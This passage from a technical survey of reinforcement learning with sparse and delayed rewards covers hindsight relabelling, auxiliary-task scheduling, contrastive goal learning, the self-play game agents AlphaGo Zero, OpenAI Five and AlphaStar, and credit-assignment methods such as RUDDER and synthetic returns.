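Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The only reward signal was whether the object was close enough to its target. A standard learner for continuous movements solved none of the tasks. With a count-based bonus, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, although sliding required the best method of choosing substitute goals. That method stored each step with four or eight goals the agent reached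 later in the same episode.

In the lifting task, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the team could not at first train the arm otherwise. They later found that this step was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but learning was faster with varied targets. Rewards based on the distance between object and target failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push could move it the wrong way and reduce the reward. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations. These results show that the policy can work outside the simulator, but five trials are too few to estimate how reliably.

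The method requires a test for whether a state meets a goal, and a way to find a goal that a given state meets. Both are easy to provide when the goal is a position in space. The method is less useful when the goal is to win at chess, because relabelling a lost game with its final board position as the goal teaches the agent how to reach a lost position.

*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extended the idea to policy-gradient methods, which then learned the 16-bit version of the bit task stably and from relatively few episodes. Hindsight credit assignment, a different method despite its name, estimates how much each action contributed to an outcome.

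### Lucky outcomes

Relabelling can mislead the agent when chance affects the result. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) added one action to an ordinary task. The action moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. With 100 states, it reaches any given goal 1 per cent of the time. But in every relabelled episode the substitute goal is the state where the agent landed, so the action appears to have succeeded. If half the stored copies are relabelled, the action seems to reach its goal about half the time. In their experiments, the agent learned to always choose it.

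Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling overestimates this action in any finite task to which the action is added, but is unbiased if nothing happens by chance and every goal can be reached from every starting state. This explains why relabelling works well in robot simulators, where the same action in the same state always has the same effect. They proposed algorithms that are unbiased even with chance events, but these have noisier updates and learn more slowly than relabelling in tasks without chance. *USHER* (2022) instead corrects the bias by reweighting the relabelled steps, which raised success rates in a range of tasks with random events.

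### Scheduled auxiliary control

UNREAL uses its auxiliary tasks to change what the network represents, but not to choose actions. In scheduled auxiliary control, which Riedmiller and colleagues developed for their robot arm, the agent both learns from its auxiliary tasks and chooses actions to pursue them.

With two blocks on the table, the arm had 13 auxiliary rewards, including some for placing one block above, below, left or right of the other. The policies for these rewards and for the main task all learned from one another's data. Twice per episode, a scheduler chose which policy the arm would follow. One version of the scheduler chose at random. The other favoured choices that had been followed by more main-task reward in the last 50 episodes.

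Even a random schedule helps, because a policy for moving a block leaves the hand close to the block, and from there the agent is much more likely to discover how to lift it.

In simulation, the main task was to stack one block on the other, with a reward only for a completed stack. The random scheduler learned this reliably after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, and the learned scheduler was faster. A standard learner without auxiliary tasks never succeeded. An agent that learned all the auxiliary tasks but always acted on its main policy, as UNREAL does, eventually learned to stack, but more slowly and much less reliably. The auxiliary tasks therefore helped both by improving the shared network and by leading the arm to situations where it could succeed.

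In a harder task, the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside. It succeeded only with the learned scheduler, though it learned to put in one block with the random scheduler.

A physical arm learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. To save time, however, the team shaped some of the auxiliary rewards on the physical arm, so that one increased with the block's height and another increased as the hand approached the block. This makes the result weaker evidence for learning from sparse rewards than the simulated stacking.

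Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues (2020) tested the method on a harder physical task in *What, not how*. A robot had to pick up a peg with a star-shaped tip and insert it into a matching hole. If the peg lay the wrong way round, the robot had to turn it over first, although its gripper could not rotate in the required direction and none of its rewards was specifically for turning the peg. The robot first inserted the peg after 5,000 episodes, or almost five days. After 21 days, it succeeded in 85 per cent of trials when the peg started the right way round and 73 per cent when it did not. It had learned to turn the peg by dropping it on the sloping side of the tray until it landed the right way round.

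Vezzani and colleagues also summed the rewards for reaching, grasping, lifting and the other skills into a single shaping reward and trained an ordinary learner on it. That robot learned to push the peg close to the hole but never got further. The two robots used different learning algorithms, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the same partial rewards can be more useful as separate tasks than as one sum.

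### Contrastive learning

Later research found a way to learn about goals without calculating any reward. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Training picks a state g₁ that really did follow later in the episode, mixes it with unrelated states g₂ to g_N, and raises

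log [exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(g₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(gⱼ))]

The networks thus learn to tell which state came later. After ideal training, the score φ(s, a)·ψ(g) equals log Q(s, a, g) minus a term that depends only on g, so for any goal, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to it. As with relabelling, even failed episodes supply training examples.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a contrastive agent the same difficult goal in every episode, with no easier ones to practise on. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg. Random actions never achieved any of these in 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then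 to push the object, then to pick it up.

The agent also did better than a version that practised on human-chosen goals of graded difficulty. Soft actor-critic, a standard learner, rarely reached the goals, even with relabelling or a detailed shaping reward. Liu and colleagues could not explain why their agent explored so well. When they replaced the two networks with a single one that scored state, action and goal together, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the separate representations matter. But the method is not a general substitute for exploration. Given an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unvisited.

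*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) tested whether contrastive learning could train much larger networks. Most reinforcement learning uses two to five layers, and one explanation is that a sparse reward carries too little information to train more. The researchers increased the depth from 4 layers to 64 and measured how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. That number rose two to five times in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes and more than 50 times with a simulated humanoid. With only 1,000 steps available, a fifty-fold gain means the four-layer humanoid spent at most 20 steps near its goal, so the largest ratios partly reflect a very weak starting point.

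Deeper networks also produced different kinds of behaviour. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. In the hardest maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers. Extra depth did not improve soft actor-critic, with or without relabelling.

A deeper network might help because it explores better or because it learns more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned only from that experience. The deep learner did far better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore improved both exploration and learning, though the extra capacity helped little without good data.

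The longest tasks still required intermediate goals. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) represent each state as a point on a sphere and learn a rotation that stands for one stage of progress. The program finds how many rotations best carry the current state to the goal and uses that number to decide how many waypoints to place between them. The agent then heads for the furthest waypoint it is likely to reach.

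With no extrinsic reward, their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes by applying forces directly to the cubes, and towers of up to five with a gripper. Agents exploring with curiosity or RND bonuses built no eight-cube towers in a billion steps. The number of waypoints had to vary with the task, since agents with a fixed number made little progress on the eight-cube tower. The experiments were all simulated, and the agent received the exact position of every cube, with the finished tower as its goal.

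## Learning from wins and losses in Go, Capture the Flag, StarCraft and Dota 2, 2016 to 2019

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved by playing against itself. Over the next three years, DeepMind and OpenAI built agents for Go, chess and several video games in which a win or loss is decided only at the end.

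The strongest agents all learned from more than wins and losses. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also learned from a search through possible moves. The Capture the Flag and Dota 2 agents also earned rewards for events during play, and the StarCraft agent also learned from records of human games.

### An opponent of equal strength

A beginner that always faces a champion loses every game and learns nothing, like an agent at Machine A before its first success. In self-play, the agent plays a copy of itself. One copy must win each game of Go, so the program wins half its games from the start, as TD-Gammon did in backgammon.

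Game results are also most informative when the agent wins half its games. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the agent wins a fraction p of its games, the variance of the return is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent wins half its games and about 0.01 when it wins one in a hundred.

In self-play, the agent's success rate stays near a half as it improves, because its opponent improves too. OpenAI (2018) described self-play as a natural curriculum for its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. In the first games, the system's characters wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training, they began to collect gold and fight over the middle of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

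In some games, though, an equal opponent does not guarantee that either side wins. In Capture the Flag, if neither team captures a flag, the game is a draw and neither earns a reward. Self-play can also cycle between strategies, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that always trains against its latest version can keep switching between them without getting better.

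OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. The Capture the Flag agents trained in a population of 30, mostly in games that either side had a nearly even chance of winning. AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, trained in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

### A training target for every move

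In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started from random play and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is.

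Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions they reached, P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term acts like an exploration bonus inside the search, since it favours moves that have a high probability but that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there.

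The visit counts then become a training target. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search keeps finding good positions behind it and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. In the first 30 moves of a game, the target for that move is then 0.5. Later in the game, the whole target goes to the most visited move. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimizes

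(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the final result and π(a) is the search's probability for the move.

The second part of this formula gives every move its own target, whoever wins. If the program plays a weak move and wins anyway, the target still favours the move the search ranked highest, whereas the basic policy-gradient update would reinforce the weak one.

The first part uses the final result of the game. Every position is labeled with that result from the perspective of the player to move, so a winning position counts as a loss if the player goes on to lose. The program averages out this noise over millions of games instead of bootstrapping to reduce it. On Machine C, such a value network would still need many episodes to learn that the left lever is the better first pull. After that, a search could compare the two levers directly, and nothing would favor either lever at the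 nine idle pulls.

Near the end of a game, some simulations also reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules. The search therefore has some correct values even when the network is still random. To keep exploring, the program mixes 25 per cent random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A lead of 200 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. Play was much stronger with search, which is why the moves it selected made good training targets. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted experts' moves more accurately, but the self-taught player played better than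 it within 24 hours of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, where a draw earned a reward of 0. The program, AlphaZero, used the same settings for every game except for the amount of exploration noise. It played 100-game matches against the strongest programs available to the team.

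| Game and opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. These times are short because AlphaZero generated its self-play games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialized chips.

The search needs an exact simulator of the game, though DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model instead of using the rules. In Dota 2 and StarCraft, players see only part of the map and choose among thousands of actions or more at each step. The agents for these games trained without a search.

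### Rewards for events during play

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, players score by carrying the other team's flag back to their own base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play two-against-two matches that lasted five minutes, or 4,500 steps. Each agent saw only the pixels on its own screen.

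The agents learned on two levels. On the lower level, each agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize its internal rewards. These set a separate reward or penalty for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. On the upper level, the program regularly compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. A clearly weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, internal rewards and training settings. Most of the copied reward values and training settings then each had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. Internal rewards that led to wins therefore spread through the population, although no agent was directly rewarded for winning.

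The method still needed human knowledge, because Jaderberg and colleagues chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Each change altered a reward by 20 per cent, so it could never turn a reward into a penalty. Training the population determined how much each event should count, and these weights changed during training. The reward for picking up the flag started high and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled.

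After about 450,000 games, a pair of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. To compare versions of the agent, Jaderberg and colleagues also ran 10,000 matches of a simpler game with no opponents, which the agents had not trained on. A population trained with Quake's standard points as rewards averaged 14 flags per match. The same kind of agent with evolved rewards averaged 23, and adding a network that worked at two speeds raised this to 37. The rise from 14 to 23 is good evidence for the evolved rewards because nothing else changed, but a game without opponents measures navigation and teamwork more than the ability to win.

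The designers of OpenAI Five wrote its reward by hand. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so an episode had about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team set the rewards once, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards.

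Winning earned 5 points, destroying a barracks earned 6, and destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5. Each unit of gold added 0.006 points, and each death subtracted 1 point. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so later events would have dominated the total. The program therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so destroying a barracks earned about 2.2 points after 20 minutes and 0.6 after 45.

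The program also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. If each of the ten heroes collects 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero. Without this step, both teams could have earned rewards indefinitely by leaving each other alone, much as the boat in CoastRunners earned points by circling in its lagoon.

With five heroes, the agent also had to work out whose actions had earned a reward. A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much the heroes shared:

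rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, that hero keeps the full 1 at τ = 0. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. In a small-scale test, agents learned fastest at first with τ = 0, but τ = 0.5 soon became better. Early in training, an agent can more easily learn what its own actions achieved from an individual reward, but only a shared reward gives a hero a reason to sacrifice itself for the team. During the main training run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1.

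Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantee does not apply. They also found by accident that the reward did not quite match the goal. When they set 128 of the network's numbers to zero, it won about 55 per cent of games against the unchanged version. They believe training had missed this improvement because the change left the shaped reward almost the same.

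### Winning as the only reward

OpenAI started with a simpler form of Dota 2 that had one hero on each side. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, expected that OpenAI had used a shaped reward, because rewarding only wins and losses "would be insane". OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) confirmed a few days later that the program had also earned rewards for simple measures such as health.

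OpenAI then trained a one-hero agent with a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off for a while partway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, which was the level of semi-professional players. OpenAI's best one-hero agent had reached 90. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a complex game from the result alone. It gives a rougher idea of how much the sparse reward lowered the final rating, because OpenAI compared the agent with its best one, not with one from a matched run.

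Berner and colleagues repeated the test with five heroes on each side. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 100 and the version that beat the world champions 254. It needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward. It played the opening poorly but coordinated its fights well near the end of the game. One would expect this if the agent learned more from the final reward about the actions shortly before it than about earlier ones.

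In Capture the Flag, by contrast, an agent rewarded only for the result of the game learned nothing, even with the help of the pixel-control and reward-prediction tasks from UNREAL. An agent rewarded with Quake's standard points did learn, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players.

The discount factor may explain part of this difference. Jaderberg and colleagues used γ = 0.99 at 15 steps per second, which gives a horizon of less than seven seconds. A minute before the end of the match, a win was worth about 0.0001 of its full value. The five-hero Dota agent had a horizon of about an hour, longer than most games. The Capture the Flag test therefore does not show that wins and losses are too rare or too noisy to learn from, because discounting gave such distant rewards almost no weight in training.

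Berner and colleagues at OpenAI also tested the effect of the horizon by taking a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They concluded that the agent could assign credit accurately over such spans, the longest of which is about 5,400 steps.

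That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The agent still received the shaped reward, so lengthening the horizon added many intermediate rewards as well as the distant result. The team also started from a skilled agent whose value function was already good. A second agent, which OpenAI later trained from scratch, matched the first with a horizon of only six minutes, so the last increase in the original run, to 14 minutes, was probably unimportant.

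### Human games as a guide

Vinyals and colleagues thought self-play alone would not explore StarCraft II well enough. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and control them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

AlphaStar therefore used human games in three ways. It first learned to predict human players' actions, which was enough to place it above 84 per cent of them. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of this imitating agent. In some games it also received a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings and units, and earned a reward for following it. This is often called a pseudo-reward, because it is not part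 of the game's result.

The team measured the effect of each step using one map and one of StarCraft's three races. The ratings below are on an Elo scale where a player that does nothing scores 0. The game's built-in "Very Easy" and "Elite" programs scored 418 and 603.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
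| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation. This suggests that human games gave the agent a good starting point and also kept it trying a variety of sensible strategies. The result for an agent trained without human games is less conclusive, because each test ended after ten billion steps and such an agent might have needed many more.

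Imitation had made exploration easier for AlphaStar, but tests showed that credit assignment remained a serious obstacle, because the agent still had to connect the result of a game with thousands of earlier actions. To make the value estimates less noisy, the value function was given information about the opponent's side during training, but the policy was not. An agent whose value function had this information won 82 per cent of its games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 per cent without it. The learning algorithm also mattered. With the basic policy update, the agent won 49 per cent of its games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73 per cent, and adding a further update towards stretches of play that had gone better than average raised it to 82 per cent.

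The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players and reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, with all three races. The training league had initially contained only agents that had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019).

### Design and computing power

Each system's design reduced some of the obstacles, and computing power overcame the rest. OpenAI Five relied on computing power the most. By OpenAI's count, it played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months before beating the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

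| System | Made easier by design | Left to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Exploration, by self-play; credit for single moves, by search | Learning position values from noisy results, over 29 million games |
| Capture the Flag | Delay and credit assignment, by rewards for events | Finding the size of each reward, with a population of 30 agents |
| OpenAI Five | Delay and credit assignment, by the shaped reward and team spirit | Exploring tactics and learning long plans, over 45,000 years of play |
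| AlphaStar | Exploration, by human games | Credit for thousands of actions, over 44 days with 32 TPUs per agent |

The table describes what each team did, not what caused its success. OpenAI Five was a single training run, and its designers changed many settings along the way. Berner and colleagues write that they chose many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after early tests "without full ablations". In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs, and at this scale each one would have taken months of computing.

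The second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch used a fifth of the computing power and beat the first in more than 98 per cent of games. This confirmed that the final training method worked, but it didn't show which parts of the method were necessary. The team's smaller tests covered only about the first week of training, but they showed that one part mattered less than the team had assumed. OpenAI had assigned heroes to areas of the map at random and penalized them for leaving, because the agents tended to move around as a group of five. An agent trained without this penalty learned almost as well.

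The evidence for the other systems has similar gaps. AlphaStar's ablations used a simplified setting and far less training than the final league. Silver and colleagues compared different networks for AlphaGo Zero but did not compare training with and without search, so their results do not show how well self-play would have learned from wins and losses alone.

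## Tracing a late reward to the action that earned it, 2018 to 2023

An eligibility trace gives the most credit to the actions just before a reward. Starting in 2018, several teams built methods that instead learn which earlier actions a reward depended on. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced key-to-door, the task most of these teams used to test their methods.

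The task has three stages. In the first, the agent can pick up a key, which earns no reward. In the second, it spends a long time collecting apples, each of which earns a reward. In the third, it can open a door for a further reward, but only if it has the key.

The apples can do more harm than the delay. In their approximation, Hung and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update for the first room as

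SNR ≈ S / (C × Var(apples) + N)

Here S is the squared size of the average update, Var(apples) is the variance of the total reward from apples, N is the noise that would remain without the apple stage, and C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apple rewards vary a lot, doubling their variance halves the ratio.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) used a version with ten apples and a door worth 1. In each episode, the apples are worth either 1 each or 10 each. An agent that collects them all earns 10 or 100 from them, so if both cases are equally likely, the standard deviation of that reward is 45. The agent would need about 32,000 episodes with the key and as many without it to detect the key's contribution of 1 as reliably as 100 pulls of each lever detect the difference between the levers in Machine C. Discounting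 cannot help, because the door comes after the apples.

### Rewards from changes in a prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces a late reward with a series of immediate ones. It trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far. After each step, the agent receives the change in that prediction as its reward.

Suppose the door is worth 1 and the apples are worth nothing. The agent picks up the key in a quarter of its episodes, and when it has the key, it opens the door 80 per cent of the time. The predicted return is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 at the start. In a successful episode, an accurate network would produce these rewards:

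| Moment | Predicted return | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The agent picks up the key | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The agent walks among the apples | 0.8 | 0 |
| The agent opens the door | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The rewards add up to 1, as before. If the agent leaves the first room without the key, the prediction falls to 0 and the agent loses 0.2. If it takes the key but misses the door, it still earns 0.6 for the key and loses 0.8 at the end.

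With perfect predictions, the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward, because later rewards average zero. A TD error based on correct values has the same property, but RUDDER's network learns its predictions from completed episodes, with the final return as its target, rather than by bootstrapping. If the network's predictions are wrong, RUDDER adds the missing amount at the end of the episode, so every episode keeps its original total reward and the optimal policies stay the same.

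If the network predicted the return from each state separately, its error would vary from state to state, and RUDDER would turn every change in the error into a false reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step and whose prediction tends to stay the same until something important happens. They also gave it the differences between successive states as input. Otherwise it could predict the return from the key in the agent's hand at the door and give no weight to the moment when the agent picked up the key.

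On three small artificial tasks that its developers designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods, RUDDER learned faster than full returns, TD(λ) or potential-based shaping in every comparison, and its lead grew with the delay. The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER improved the final score of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on 29 games and lowered it on 23. If improvement and decline were equally likely on each game, RUDDER would improve at least 29 scores about a quarter of the time. The gains were larger on four games that the developers chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, but each result came from only three training runs.

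Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and may create false rewards. In the Atari tests, it processed the games in pieces of 500 frames. A change in the prediction can also reflect luck. If the agent sees in the first room that the apples will be valuable, the prediction jumps, and whatever the agent did just before receives a reward.

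Later methods simplified the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that learns rewards for every step that add up to the episode's return. Another divides the return equally among the steps. A third estimates the return from a random subset of steps, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

### Sending value back through memory

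Hung and colleagues gave their agent a memory with one entry for each step. The agent learns which entries to look up when it predicts its return. At the door, the best clue is whether it picked up the key, so it learns to look up that moment. Their method, temporal value transport, treats a strong lookup as a sign that the remembered step mattered and increases that step's reward:

rₜ ← rₜ + αwₜV̂

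V̂ is the return the agent predicts at the time of the lookup, wₜ is the share of the lookup that falls on step t, and α is a discount for the whole jump. If V̂ is 5, α is 0.9 and half of the lookup falls on the step where the agent picks up the key, that step earns an extra 2.25, however long the apple stage lasts.

Only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably in three-dimensional rooms with a 30-second apple stage. In another task, the agent had to find a coloured square in the first stage and choose the matching one in the third. Other agents succeeded only when they happened to see the square, but the agent with value transport learned to look for it. It also learned a five-stage task in which it needed a key to see the square.

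In a further test, an ordinary agent with γ = 1 also learned key-to-door when the apple rewards varied little, but it failed as the variation grew. This is strong evidence that the difficulty came more from noise in these unrelated rewards than from the length of the delay.

Value transport assumes that whatever helps to predict a reward also helped to earn it. It sends back the whole predicted return, including any part unrelated to the key. Hung and colleagues call the method a heuristic and note that mistaken lookups can distort behaviour in tasks that do not need it. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent with value transport usually matched the same agent without it, but did slightly worse on one.

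### Synthetic returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, pointed out that value transport requires both the early event and the later lookup to fall within one stretch of training data, which is impractical in very long games. They instead trained a model to explain each reward by the states that came before it:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) Σₖ c(sₖ)

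The sum covers all earlier states in the episode. The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter for this reward. Once the model has learned c, the program can add αc(sₜ), the synthetic return, to the agent's reward as soon as the agent enters state sₜ. The model accounts for the door's reward separately from the apples' rewards, so the apples add no noise to the key's credit.

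In a grid version of key-to-door, the synthetic return was high when the agent picked up the key and close to zero at other times. The agent learned to collect the apples and open the door, while the same agent without synthetic returns learned only to collect the apples. In another test, the agent tried to catch 20 falling balls and found out how many it had caught only at the end. It caught all 20 after 60 million steps with synthetic returns, but averaged 13 after 200 million steps without them.

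The best-known result was on Skiing, where all the penalties arrive at the end. The agent's best run reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. IMPALA, the underlying agent, failed to learn the game on its own. For Skiing, Raposo and colleagues also changed how the model was trained, and they got the best results when the agent ignored the game's own reward. They report that results varied greatly between runs and settings, so the comparison of best runs shows that the method can learn despite a long delay but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

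The method assumes that contributions add up and that earlier states matter for only one later reward. The associations it finds also may not be causal. If an agent with the key always leaves the first room through the same exit, the exit predicts the door's reward just as well as the key does, and the model can divide the credit between them in any way.

### The chance of an action in hindsight

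Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared the probability of an action before and after the outcome is known. Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that outcome y followed. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, y) = π(a | s) P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) gives

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

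The ratio on the left therefore measures how much the action changed the chance of the outcome. It is 1 if the action made no difference, above 1 if the action raised that chance and below 1 if the action lowered it.

In Machine C, a random agent pulls the left lever first in half of its episodes and wins half the time. The left lever came first in 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6 of its wins. The ratio is therefore 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the left lever and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the right. Multiplying each ratio by the average reward of 0.5 gives the correct values, 0.6 and 0.4. For the other nine pulls, each lever is equally likely whether or not the agent wins, so the ratio is 1 and they receive no credit.

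When the outcome is a later state, the same reasoning gives

Q(sₜ, a) = r(sₜ, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | sₜ)) rₜ₊ₖ]

with the sum starting at k = 1. The average covers all episodes from sₜ, whatever the agent did there, so one episode can improve the estimates for actions the agent did not take. As *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains, the immediate reward r(sₜ, a) needs its own estimate, because h concerns only later states.

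The agent has to learn h, usually by training a network to predict which action it took. The method removes the noise in Machine C only if those predictions are accurate. With 100 wins in 200 episodes, the share of wins that began with the left lever has a standard error of about 0.05. The true share differs from 0.5 by only twice that, and the shares for the idle pulls vary just as much. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same as for the policy-gradient update without a baseline. The method improves on that update only if h can be learned from more data than one update uses, or from similar situations. Older episodes are of limited use because h changes whenever the policy does.

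Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. One resembled Machine B with identical idle steps and random rewards along the way. Short bootstrapped updates failed on it, and the noise slowed learning from full returns. Hindsight credit based on the final state was least affected by the noise. A version based on the return did no better than the standard method, because the return included the noise.

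Later papers addressed larger problems. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) studied how to learn h from limited data and how to combine it with a baseline. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) aimed to make the estimated ratios stable enough for policy-gradient training. The return-based version is especially sensitive to small estimates of h because it multiplies the return by 1 − π/h. If π = 0.5 and h is estimated at 0.01, this factor is −49.

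### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. An ordinary policy-gradient update would reinforce Alice's mistakes. Her baseline can account for Megan's ability only after the game, and doing so makes the win unsurprising.

Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, replaces the usual advantage with

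Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φₜ)

where Φₜ is information from later in the episode. In their version of key-to-door, the useful information is the value of the apples. Suppose the agent collects every apple, takes the key half the time and always opens the door when it can. The ordinary baseline is then 55.5.

| Episode | Return | Return minus ordinary baseline | Return minus hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
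| Key, apples worth 10 | 101 | 45.5 | 0.5 |
| No key, apples worth 10 | 100 | 44.5 | −0.5 |
| Key, apples worth 1 | 11 | −44.5 | 0.5 |
| No key, apples worth 1 | 10 | −45.5 | −0.5 |

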